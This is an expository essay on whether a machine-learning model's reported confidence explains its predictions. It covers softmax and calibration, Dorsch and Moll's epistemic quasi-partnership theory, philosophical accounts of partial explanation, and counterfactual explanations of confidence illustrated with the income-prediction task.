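# Whether a model's reported confidence explains why it made a prediction

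## What a model's confidence is and what it might explain

Decision-support systems are computer systems that advise a person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a social worker deciding whether to investigate a family. Many of them use a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. The system often shows a prediction with a confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to that prediction being correct. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, give a typical example: "The model is 90% confident that this person earns over $50,000."

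The example comes from the income prediction task, which researchers often use to study how people use a model's advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, built their version from 1994 US census records on 48,842 people. Their model took eight facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. One profile describes a 50-year-old married white man with ten years of education, who works 40 hours a week in a private-sector executive or managerial job. Suppose the model predicts with 90% confidence that he earns over $50,000, and the person using the system asks why. It is not obvious whether the 90% belongs in the answer. Dorsch and Moll hold that it does, in part. To decide, we need to be clear about what the number is and what the person was asking.

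### From scores to a label

A classifier is a model that picks one option, its label, from a fixed list. Here the list has two entries, "over $50,000" and "under $50,000". From the facts about the person the model computes a score for each label, and these scores can be any numbers at all. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

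Here $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Let the score for "over $50,000" be 2.2 and the score for "under $50,000" be 0. Then $e^{2.2}$ is about 9.03 and $e^0$ is 1, for a total of 10.03. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual set-up, in which the predicted label is the one with the highest score and the confidence is the highest probability. In this example, the model predicts "over $50,000" with 90% confidence.

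Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the option with the highest score always gets the highest probability, and a program could find the label from the raw scores without computing probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so 5.2 and 3 give the same 0.90 and 0.10. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45, but the label stays the same. With two labels, the higher probability cannot fall below one half, so confidences in the income task run from 50% to 100%.

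Gradient-boosted tree models also derive the label and the confidence from the same number. Many small decision trees each output a number, and the sign of the sum determines the label. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives a toy example in which two trees classify iris flowers as *Iris setosa* or "other". The trees output −3 and −2 for one flower. The sum is −5, so the label is *setosa*. The sigmoid function, which is softmax for two labels with one score held at zero, converts −5 into a probability of 0.0067 for "other", or a confidence of about 99.3% in *setosa*.

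### What goes by the name of confidence

The top probability is only one of the numbers that people call confidence. Zhang and colleagues used it but presented it as a frequency, telling participants how many times out of 10 the model's prediction was correct on similar individuals. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used the margin for the income task, which is the highest probability minus the second highest. For the executive, the margin would be 80%. A margin is not the probability of being right, and it can drop to zero. The two scales are easy to confuse, since a "57.8%" in that study corresponds to a top probability of about 79%.

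An ensemble is a group of models given the same prediction task, and its confidence can be the share of models that vote for an answer. If 90 of 100 models vote for "over $50,000", the ensemble reports 90%. This number measures agreement among the models, each of which may have only barely favored its answer. Researchers can also measure agreement in a language model, a system that generates text, by asking it the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree.

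A confidence can also come from a separate estimator, a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. Machine translation has used such estimators for years, a practice called quality estimation. One program translates, and another estimates how good the translation is without a correct version to compare it with. For language models, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a trained estimator called a probe with answer agreement and verbal confidence, on three models and seven datasets. The probe generally did best for two of the models, and verbal confidence did best for the third.

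Verbal confidence is what a language model states when someone asks it how sure it is, as in "I am 80% sure". The same model also has softmax probabilities, because it produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and assigns each possible next token a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call the two "not interchangeable", and an experiment by Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, shows how much the token probability alone can change. They had five open language models answer four sets of questions, giving a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then held the answer and the stated probability fixed and measured the answer's token probability with different text in front of it. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the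 prompt that had originally produced it.

There is also evidence of a split inside the models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it tested have a fairly accurate internal signal of whether they are right, and that the signal behind their verbal confidence runs in an almost unrelated direction. So, at least for language models, anyone who claims that "the model's confidence" explains something needs to specify which number they mean.

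Accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score describe a whole model rather than a single prediction. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Precision is the share of people labeled "over $50,000" who really earn that much, and recall is the share of people who really earn that much whom the model finds. The F1 score combines precision and recall. Dorsch and Moll count precision, recall and F1 among the ways to compute model confidence, although they add that studies in this area mostly use probabilities for single predictions. In the income task, the main model of Zhang and colleagues had an accuracy of 84%, which is the same figure for everyone in the census. The executive's 90% applies only to his case, and the next person may get 55%.

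### Calibration

Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that predictions made at 90% are right 90% of the time. When they are, and when the same holds at every other level, the model is calibrated. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

If a calibrated model labels 200 people, 100 at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, it gets about 90 right in the first group and 60 in the second, for an accuracy of about 75%. A second model might report the same confidences but get 80 and 70 right. Its accuracy is also 75%, but it is overconfident by ten points in the first group and underconfident by ten in the second. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by group size, which is 0.10 here. A third model could report 75% for all 200 people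 and get 150 right. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Calibration is therefore measured over many predictions. If the executive actually earns $40,000, that doesn't show 90% was the wrong confidence to report.

Calibration varies across real models. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were badly overconfident, and that temperature scaling, a simple adjustment to the scores, corrected much of this. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Zhang and colleagues found that their income models' confidence matched their accuracy very well. Verbal confidence is less consistently calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues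 (2026) tested it in 15 leading language models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right. Users can seldom look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included it.

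### Four questions about one prediction

"Why did the model predict that this man earns over $50,000?" sounds like one question. The person asking may want to know any of four things:

- why this label and not another;
- why the system gave a prediction at all;
- why one should believe it;
- why the model is this confident.

People often rely on context to show which they mean. According to research reviewed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an explanation always answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example that Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. To explain that, one would need to add that he hates tea.

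In the income case, too, the confidence can explain why the system shows a prediction without explaining why the model chose that label. Suppose the system withholds its prediction whenever the confidence is below 80%. Then "because the confidence was 90%" explains why the user sees a prediction. But the user would also have seen one if the model had predicted "under $50,000" at 90%, so this answer doesn't explain why the model chose "over $50,000" instead. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts a condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton for explaining such choices: an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart for Q. The man's executive job might qualify, if it raised the score for "over $50,000" and a clerk's job would not have.

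Reasons to believe a prediction are different from the causes of it. A payslip for $70,000 would be an excellent reason to believe that the man earns over $50,000, but it would not explain the model's prediction, because the model never saw it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagine somebody who thinks a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but gives nobody else a reason to share it. Philosophers also distinguish normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which the person acting took to favour it (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A calibrated 90% gives the user a reason to believe the prediction, but whether it also explains the prediction is disputed.

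An explanation of the label may not explain why the model's confidence is 90% rather than, say, 60%. Chagas and colleagues imagine two irises that a model labels *setosa*, one with 98% confidence and the other with 51%. Both have the same petal length and width, and those measurements guarantee the label regardless of the flower's other features. The petal measurements therefore correctly explain the label for both flowers, but they cannot explain the 47-point difference in confidence. Likewise, if being a married executive guaranteed the label "over $50,000", it would explain that label equally well at 90% confidence and at 55%.

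Dorsch and Moll's claim is about why the model "made the prediction it did", which could fit more than one of the four questions. Much of the disagreement depends on which question people take that phrase to mean.

### The two standard kinds of explanation

Designers of decision-support systems can already explain a prediction without mentioning confidence. One way is a feature-importance explanation, which is a list or chart of how much each input pushed the prediction one way or the other. Zhang and colleagues showed participants a chart with a bar for each of the eight facts, orange if the fact pushed towards an income above $50,000 and blue if it pushed towards one below. Another bar showed the starting point, since a person with average values on everything is unlikely to earn that much. If the orange bars added up to more than the blue, the model predicted "over $50,000". Confidence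 is low when the two sides nearly cancel, so a reader who knows how to add up the bars can get some idea of the confidence from the chart.

These charts are less reliable than they look. Zhang and colleagues computed theirs with Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among the inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that when a popular tool of this kind is run repeatedly on an unchanged model, the ranking of the inputs can shift between runs, sometimes about as much as a random ranking would, even for predictions at 90% confidence or more.

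A counterfactual explanation states how the output would change if certain inputs were different. In a standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. A program finds such an explanation by searching for a small change to the inputs that produces the other outcome. The applicant learns what the decision depended on without having to understand how the model works internally.

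Le and colleagues applied this method to confidence. Their program looks for a small change that moves the confidence past a chosen level without changing the label. In one case, the model predicts an income below $50,000 for a married 63-year-old service worker who works 12 hours a week, with a margin of 57.8%. Changing the occupation to manager lowers the margin to 30.1%, equivalent to the top probability falling from about 79% to 65%, but leaves the label the same. The occupation therefore accounts for part of the model's confidence in this case.

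## The view that confidence explains a prediction in part

Dorsch and Moll's paper is mainly about what a decision-support system should tell the people who use it. The claim that confidence explains a prediction takes up one footnote. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People explain their decisions partly by saying how confident they were.
2. When they do this, their confidence really is part of why they decided as they did.
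3. A model's confidence stands to its prediction as a person's confidence stands to a decision.
4. So a model's confidence explains, in part, why the model made the prediction it did.

The first premise is hard to deny, and Dorsch and Moll illustrate it with a doctor. The argument could fail at either of the next two steps. Not everything people say when they account for a decision explains it, and "I was sure" may only reassure the listener. Even if a person's confidence does explain a decision, a model's confidence might be too different to do the same.

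Dorsch and Moll claim only that confidence explains a prediction in part, so the most obvious objection, that "90%" leaves out the man's job, his education and everything else the model used, does not refute them. A struck match partly explains a fire, even though the fire also needed oxygen. To refute Dorsch and Moll, a critic has to show that the confidence contributes nothing to the explanation. But such a modest claim is easy to satisfy, and its interest depends on how much the confidence explains and which question it helps to answer.

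### Epistemic quasi-partners

The footnote belongs to a larger proposal, Dorsch and Moll's theory of epistemic quasi-partnerships ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). A decision-support system contributes something its user lacks, as an expert colleague would, but unlike a colleague it cannot bear responsibility for the outcome. Dorsch and Moll therefore call the partnership "a kind of fiction", which they think is worth keeping because it helps designers work out what the system should display. On their theory, people trust a partner who explains decisions as sound reasoners do, by giving reasons, responding to counterexamples and saying how confident they are, so designers should build systems that do the same.

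Dorsch and Moll motivate this view with a story about two hikers who disagree about which path to take at a crossroads in the mountains. The first knows the terrain but nothing about navigation technology, while the second is an expert in the technology but doesn't know the terrain. The first hiker stands for the user and the second for the system. Before changing her mind, the first hiker would want to hear the second's reasons, so that she could check them against what she knows of the terrain. She would also want to know what he would recommend if conditions were different and how confident he is.

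On this view, systems should therefore give reasons, counterfactuals and confidence, which Dorsch and Moll combine in a template. The system recommends an action, with confidence *x*, because of some fact P. If P were false, confidence in that action would drop to *y*, and the system would recommend a different action, with confidence *z*. For the executive in the income task, the explanation might read: "The prediction is over $50,000 (90%) because he has an executive job. If he did not, confidence in that prediction would drop to 40%, and the prediction would be under $50,000 (60%)."

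Much of this explanation doesn't depend on the percentages. "Over $50,000, because he is an executive; otherwise under" is already an explanation. But the percentages add how much the job mattered. Suppose that a second man is also an executive, and that without the job the model's confidence in "over $50,000" would fall from 55% to 45%. The label changes in both cases, so the version without numbers is the same for both men. The percentages show that the job moved the model's confidence in "over $50,000" by 50 points for the first man and only 10 for the second, which a bare "90%" wouldn't show.

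Dorsch presented the theory to a discussion group at the Czech Technical University in Prague, and two of its members, Peleška and Krutský (2025), wrote it up in *John Dorsch*. One of his main examples was a system that helps social workers assess possible child abuse. A counterfactual there might be what the system would have recommended if there had been one more call about the family. Dorsch acknowledged that it is hard to say which imagined changes are close enough to the real case to count. This matters for the template because *y* and *z* depend on what the designer puts in place of P. The model may react quite differently if the executive becomes a clerk than if he becomes a salesman.

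The 2024 paper is a preprint. According to the publication list on Dorsch's website, *John's Research*, it belongs to a chapter with a slightly different title in *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Vincent Müller and others. In *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, Moll and Dorsch (2025) extended the proposal to programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They reviewed work from 2017 to 2025 and found two main strategies. "Constructive" methods generate an explicit explanation, while "supportive" methods provide visual or textual cues and leave users to infer the reasoning. Confidence is still one of the framework's three elements, but under this division a percentage alone seems to be a cue at most. They also found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations lead to better decisions.

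### Partial explanations

The strongest support for "in part" comes from two philosophers who were writing about explanation in general. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning everything that led up to it. In one of his examples, the causal history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tire, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the causes of each. Nobody ever gives the whole history, but someone who mentions only the ice has still explained the crash in part.

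Peter Railton reached a similar view in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981). He imagined an ideal text containing everything relevant to why an event happened, including the laws of nature involved. Nobody writes such texts, but he held that a statement is explanatory to the extent that it gives information about what the ideal text would contain.

On either account, it does not matter that a confidence leaves most of the story out. It only has to give some information about what led to the prediction. For a softmax classifier with two labels it does, because anyone can run the formula backwards. If the model reports 90% for "over $50,000", then

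$$z_{\text{over}} - z_{\text{under}} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.2$$

The score for "over $50,000" was 2.2 higher than the score for "under $50,000", and the program chose "over $50,000" because its score was higher. The percentage therefore gives information about what caused the label, even if the program never used the percentage to choose it. This seems a better defense than the one in the footnote, since it does not depend on models being like people.

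One objection to this view is that the percentage might be a sign of what caused the label without being part of the explanation. A ringing smoke alarm is a sign of smoke, and smoke may be why people are coughing, but the ringing does not explain the coughing. A defender of the view can reply that "90% confident" is another way of stating the gap, just as a temperature in Fahrenheit is another way of stating one in Celsius.

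With two labels and unadjusted softmax probabilities, the reply is right, because each score gap corresponds to exactly one percentage. With more labels, it starts to fail because the same percentage can correspond to different gaps. A top probability of 50% might mean that the runner-up had 49%, which is a score gap of about 0.02, or that fifty other labels had 1% each, which is a gap of about 3.9. The reply also fails for confidences that do not come from the scores, such as those of a separate estimator. Verbal confidence might or might not reflect the scores.

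Lewis's standard is also very broad. Under it, the fact that someone switched the computer on partly explains the prediction, since it is part of the prediction's causal history. Lewis could accept this, because he distinguished what counts as explanatory information from what makes an explanation good. An answer can be true and explanatory but still give the person asking very little information, or nothing new.

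Lewis also considered questions of the form "why this rather than that?" For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. The invitation was part of the history of that trip, and presumably would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. By this test, "90% confident" alone again fails to explain the label, because it fits either one. "The model was 90% confident in 'over $50,000'" does better, but only because it names the predicted label, and it comes close to repeating that this label had the higher score. Lewis's account therefore supports the view that confidence is explanatory, but suggests that it explains very little about why the model chose one label over the other.

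Railton used probabilities in another way, to explain chance events such as the radioactive decay of an atom. In his view, we explain the decay by citing the relevant laws and the probability they gave it, even if that probability was tiny. The executive's 90% is different because it is the probability that the prediction is correct, not the probability that the model would make it. An ordinary classifier that receives the same eight facts again will predict "over $50,000" every time.

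Language models can differ in this respect, because they often choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If the token for "over" has a probability of 0.90, the model will produce it in about nine runs out of ten. That number is then the chance of the output, and Railton's account would count it as explanatory. It is also the chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated.

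### Short explanations that track behavior

An incomplete explanation can still be true. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that may not match how the system computes its answer. He calls an explanation complete if it describes the whole mechanism, faithful if it matches how the system computes its answer, and interpretable if the person affected can understand it. Zerilli thinks that judging whether a decision was justified often requires only an interpretable explanation, whereas critics of explainable AI often want a complete and faithful one as well.

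Zerilli gives the example of a city council that bans tall buildings. Learning that the majority wanted to protect recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to do so would be much more useful to residents than scans of each member's brain in the lead-up to the vote. People are opaque in much the same way as neural networks, yet we accept such explanations from officials. Zerilli sees no general reason to ask more of a machine that takes over an official's job.

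He requires the explanation to be brief, which it can be if it describes the system as though it had beliefs and goals. Here he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a rational player who knows the rules and wants to win. The explanation must also allow someone to predict the system's output, even on new cases, much better than by guessing.

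Zerilli illustrates this with a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose it has learned a few general rules, one of which is that prisoners over 21 whose offense rates above 8 on a ten-point scale are high-risk. We can use these rules to predict, without knowing anything about its internal calculations, that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with an offense rated 7 as low-risk.

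A confidence score is brief, and it fits this vocabulary because people hold beliefs more or less firmly. Zerilli writes of a network that "encodes a strong belief" about which category a case belongs to. But confidence is much less useful for predicting the model's behavior. A user who knows only that the model was 90% confident about the executive cannot predict its output for a clerk. Confidence helps somewhat, because in many models a small change to the inputs is less likely to reverse a prediction at 90% than one at 51%. But it does not show which changes would reverse the prediction. The counterfactual in Dorsch and Moll's template does, so Zerilli's argument supports the full template better than it supports the claim about confidence.

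In another of his examples, a network learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures mostly stood in snow. People who learn that the network relied on snow can dismiss its prediction as unjustified, but a reported confidence of 97% would not have revealed the problem.

### Certainty as a separate question

Researchers counted certainty as part of explainability well before Dorsch and Moll did. In 2010, Brian Lim and Anind Dey presented a toolkit for context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to things like a user's location or activity. It could generate eight types of explanation, including certainty. In *How Sure are You?* (2019), Johansson and Sönströd note that the expert systems of earlier decades, which applied rules written by people, were designed to answer "how" and "why" questions. They argue that an explainable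 system should also be able to answer "How sure are you?" by giving each prediction a confidence that users can easily understand.

This work supports Dorsch and Moll on the practical question of what a system should display, but it gives less support to the footnote. Lim and Dey listed certainty alongside "why" and "why not", and Johansson and Sönströd propose adding a question to the old ones. Neither pair treats the degree of certainty as an answer to "why". A system can display its confidence together with an explanation of its prediction without the confidence being part of that explanation.

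### Tensions within the theory

Dorsch and Moll themselves write that confidence does not reveal how the model reached its prediction. They use this point against a rival theory, which holds that people come to trust a system by learning how it generates its outputs. They argue that this theory cannot account for user studies in which showing confidence increased trust. In their view, confidence makes the model's results comprehensible by presenting them in the way people explain their own decisions.

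This view does not outright contradict itself. One can know that a car crashed because the driver was drunk without knowing how alcohol slows the brain. But drunkenness is a cause of the crash. If confidence only makes a result easier to understand, it may describe the prediction more fully without explaining why the model made it. Someone who asks why the model predicted "over $50,000" learns something from hearing that it was not a close call, but might reasonably ask "why?" again.

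Their broader theory does not depend on the footnote, either. In the story of the hikers, the partner's confidence matters because it indicates how reliable his advice is. When Dorsch and Moll give examples of sound practice, they also list describing one's confidence and giving reasons as separate items. A designer could follow all their advice and display a confidence next to every prediction while believing that the confidence does not explain the prediction at all.

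A more damaging problem is that the percentages in the template can come from whole-model scores, such as accuracy or precision. For the income model with an accuracy of 84%, the explanation would read, "The prediction is 'over $50,000' (84%) because he is an executive; if he were not, confidence in that prediction would drop to 84%." The accuracy cannot drop, because it is the same for everybody. Precision works only slightly better. It can differ between the two labels, so it could supply *x* and *z*, but there is no separate precision for "over $50,000" in the imagined case where the man has another job.

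*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), an earlier paper, makes a claim that suits such scores better. It argues that scores such as F1 are a good index of a system's competence and help people decide how far to rely on it. A surgeon's success rate is also an index of competence, and it may be an excellent reason to choose her, but it does not explain why she decided to operate on a particular patient rather than send him home. The footnote's claim can be right only if "confidence" means a number for the individual prediction.

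### Two objections from Prague

Peleška and Krutský are sympathetic to the theory and plan to work with Dorsch on applying it, but they raise two difficulties. The first is that it is often not feasible to give a confidence for each prediction, because most evaluation metrics, such as accuracy, describe overall performance.

For probabilistic classifiers, the objection is too strong. Softmax classifiers and gradient-boosted trees already provide a probability for each prediction. That probability may be badly calibrated, though. Johansson and Sönströd consider this a serious problem and call probabilistic classifiers "notorious for being poorly calibrated". They add that models that predict a quantity, such as an income in dollars, typically cannot quantify their confidence in individual predictions. Dorsch and Moll partly anticipate the difficulty by limiting their proposal to systems for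 which reliable confidence scores are possible.

Johansson and Sönströd recommend two remedies. For predictions of quantities, such as income, they suggest conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the designer sets aside 999 people whose incomes are known and whom the model has not seen in training. The model predicts each person's income, and the designer ranks the errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th error is $12,000, a prediction of $60,000 for the next person becomes a range from $48,000 to $72,000. Ranges made this way contain the true income at least 90% of the time. But everyone's range is equally wide in this version, so its width doesn't show that one prediction is less certain than another. More elaborate versions give wider ranges to harder cases.

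For labels, they suggest Venn predictors, which place a new case in a group of similar cases and count how many have each label. Suppose the executive's group contains 99 people, 89 of whom earn over $50,000. The method adds him to the group and calculates the share of people who earn over $50,000 twice, counting him first as one of them and then as someone who earns less. The results are 90 out of 100 and 89 out of 100, so his probability of earning over $50,000 is between 89% and 90%. Both methods have mathematical guarantees, as long as future cases come from the same population as the ones set aside. A model built on census records from 1994 would not meet that condition today.

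Reliable confidences for individual predictions are therefore available for many systems, but they can make the footnote's claim harder to defend. The Venn predictor's figure comes from counting the incomes of other people after training has finished. It is a better guide to whether the prediction is right than to the scores that produced it. The same goes for temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant. Dividing by about 1.77 lowers a confidence of 98% to 90% without changing the label or anything that led to it. The 90% may well be the better number to show a user, but it is hard to see why it would explain the label better. A user who does not know the constant also cannot recover the original gap between the scores.

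The second difficulty is that the theory does not require explanations to be true to the model. Peleška and Krutský want to add a fidelity condition, so that explanations reflect the model's actual reasoning and are not generic or oversimplified. If this means only that the model must have computed the confidence it displays, softmax probabilities meet the condition. Verbal confidence may not, given the evidence that it can differ from a language model's internal signal of whether it is right. If the condition means that an explanation must show how the model arrived at its prediction, then no confidence meets it, as Dorsch and Moll admit.

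Zerilli would reject the stricter requirement. He discusses a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race, but not from race itself. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading about what the model used. He thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect a real pattern. This defense applies only to explanations that track the model's behavior, so it does not cover a confidence percentage on its own.

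The fidelity condition matters most for the rest of the template. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, warns that fluent explanations may not reflect the factors that drive a model's decisions. A system could tell the user "over $50,000 (90%), because he is an executive" when the model had relied mainly on his being married. Even if the 90% were perfectly calibrated, it would not reveal that the stated reason was wrong.

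## The view that confidence is evidence and itself needs explaining

A critic of Dorsch and Moll can agree that systems should display a confidence level and still deny that it explains the label. On this view, "90% confident" gives the user a reason to believe the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "over $50,000" for the executive rather than "under". It also raises the question of why the model's confidence is so high.

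No single paper sets out the whole view. The idea that confidence is evidence comes from the philosophy of testimony, which studies how people learn from what others tell them. The idea that confidence itself needs explaining comes mostly from computer scientists who build explanations of confidence. Dorsch has contributed to both.

### An expert's confidence as a reason to believe

A patient who cannot read a heart scan may still believe that one of her valves leaks, because her cardiologist is sure of it. Hardwig's 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence" defended beliefs like hers. It argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think that an expert has it. Dorsch and Moll cite Hardwig and another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, in a footnote separate from the one about explanation. There they treat the model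 as an expert authority whose confidence in a claim is normally a good reason to believe it.

A cardiologist's confidence is normally evidence because she tends to be right when she is sure, and her patient has some reason to think so, such as her training. For a model, the corresponding condition is calibration, which users can seldom check.

Some philosophers hold that people who tell us something give us an assurance as well as evidence, and that we can hold them responsible if it turns out to be false. A model cannot bear responsibility, so its confidence, unlike an expert's word, can only be evidence, like a barometer reading.

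It can still be strong evidence, and a user can combine it with what she already knows. If the model is calibrated, 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the executive earns over $50,000. Suppose the user also knows that he rents a room in a shared flat. Among people who match him on the eight facts in the model, suppose this is three times as common for those earning under $50,000 as for those earning over. She should then divide the odds by three:

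$$\frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{1}{3}=3$$

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. The user calculated this without knowing why the model chose its label, but she needed to know that the model had not already taken the rented room into account. If she also lowered the odds because he has only ten years of education, she would be counting his education twice, since it is one of the eight facts.

Dorsch and Moll move from evidence to explanation when they discuss Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Participants saw the model's confidence as a sentence, which can be true or false, and Dorsch and Moll think this makes it similar to the reasons people give. They criticise feature-importance charts because non-experts struggle to extract reasons from them for beliefs such as "the model's prediction is correct". A calibrated confidence gives people such a reason, but a payslip would also give them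 a reason to believe a prediction about someone's income, without explaining why the model made it. Dorsch and Moll therefore need another premise to show that confidence explains the prediction, and the only one they offer is the parallel with how people explain their decisions.

### A second score for child-welfare screeners

Dorsch and Deroy give a fuller account of confidence as evidence. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. For each call, the tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score of up to 20. The score is meant to predict how likely child-welfare services are to be involved in the case in the long run. If the score reaches a threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a staff member called a screener decides, using the score as one piece of information.

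Dorsch and Deroy think that the many guidelines recommending "trustworthy" AI of this kind have the wrong goal. To trust people in the full moral sense is to expect them to do the right thing for the right reasons, and Dorsch and Deroy argue that current AI cannot act for moral reasons. They add that it would not help the screener much if it could. If a morally perfect person replaced the tool and scored a case at 18, the screener would still not know whether the score was accurate, because someone with good intentions can still misjudge which children are at risk.

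Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is most useful when there is no record of competence. For example, you might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know they will be careful. A tool trained on past cases with known outcomes has a record, so the screener can rely on that instead. They use "reliability" to mean consistent competence, including in situations that could have arisen but did not. In a study they cite, screeners thought the tool was unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they reran it on the same case.

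By "enough" in the paper's subtitle, Dorsch and Deroy mean that communicating reliability is enough without moral trust. They propose that the tool display a second score for its confidence in the first. The screener would then have much more reason to rely on an 18 at 80% confidence than on an 18 at 20%.

They also want the tool to explain the second score. If it reported 90% confidence in an 18, the explanation might include a parent's recent substance-abuse charges and the 20% confidence it would have reported without them. So a few months before the footnote appeared, Dorsch was already treating confidence as something that needs explaining.

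The footnote could still be right, because a model's confidence could explain its prediction and also need explaining itself. Ice on the road can explain a crash even though something else, such as a cold night, explains the ice. Refuting the footnote takes a separate argument that confidence doesn't explain the prediction.

But there are good practical reasons to explain the confidence. The tool's score tends to rise as allegations accumulate, and screeners know that parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly. A screener who recognizes such a dispute can discount the tool's confidence if it depends mainly on the number of calls, but she should not if it depends on the substance-abuse charges. She can't tell which it depends on from the 90% figure alone.

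Dorsch and Deroy make a similar point about emotions. They write that if the tool reported that fear had guided its score, the screener would have to investigate why. The same is true of confidence, although if the confidence is calibrated, the screener at least knows how often such predictions are right.

Their example also has problems. Dorsch and Deroy say the tool uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. This is the probability that services will be involved with the family, which is roughly what the screening score already expresses. The method does not give a separate probability that 18 is the right score. Removing the charges would also probably change the score itself. If the confidence in 18 fell to 20%, the most probable score might be 12, and the tool would show that instead. The charges would then explain the score of 18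 as well as the high confidence in it. Dorsch and Deroy also treat "F1-score" and "model confidence" as the same thing, but F1 measures a whole model's performance, so it could not fall from 90% to 20% for one family.

### Changing the confidence but not the label

Le and colleagues write that confidence scores are "just another model output", so users may want to know why the model is confident before they accept the score. Their method answers questions of the form "Why is the confidence this high, rather than below *T*?", where the user picks *T*. Given a person *x* with confidence *U*(*x*), a program searches for the altered person *x′* who minimizes

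$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_{1,w}+\lvert U(x')-T\rvert$$

under two conditions: *U*(*x′*) must be below *T*, and the label must stay the same. The first term adds up the changes to the person's features. It divides each by how much that feature typically varies, so that a year of age and a year of schooling need not count equally. The second term keeps the new confidence close to *T*. To explain why a confidence is not higher, the program requires *U*(*x′*) to be above *T* instead.

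The model labeled the 63-year-old service worker in the first section "under $50,000". *T* was 45% for him, and changing his occupation to manager lowered the margin from 57.8% to 30.1%.

Explanations like this are closely related to ordinary counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would reverse the label. Le and colleagues used logistic regression, so we can calculate from the margins that the score for "under" was originally ahead by about 1.32 and that the change of occupation cut this lead to about 0.62. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, so the same change would move anyone's score about 0.70 towards "over". If "under" led by only 0.5 for another service worker, becoming a manager would reverse his label. Being a service worker therefore helps explain the confidence in the first case and the label in the second, and neither explanation needs to cite the confidence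 as a cause.

### What the user studies tested

Le and colleagues tested their explanations in two studies. The 180 participants were all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half of them dealt with income predictions and half with predictions of whether an employee would leave a company. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) had already reported the same results in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, which is the version Dorsch and Moll cite.

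Each study had three groups of 30. One group saw tables of altered cases with the confidence for each. Another saw graphs of how the confidence varied as a single feature changed. The control group saw no explanations.

All participants answered the same ten questions. Each question described three people and asked participants to pick the one whose prediction the model would be most confident about. In one question, all three were married 25-year-olds with bachelor's degrees who worked 30 hours a week, and only their occupations differed. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. Participants then rated their trust in the model on a ten-point scale.

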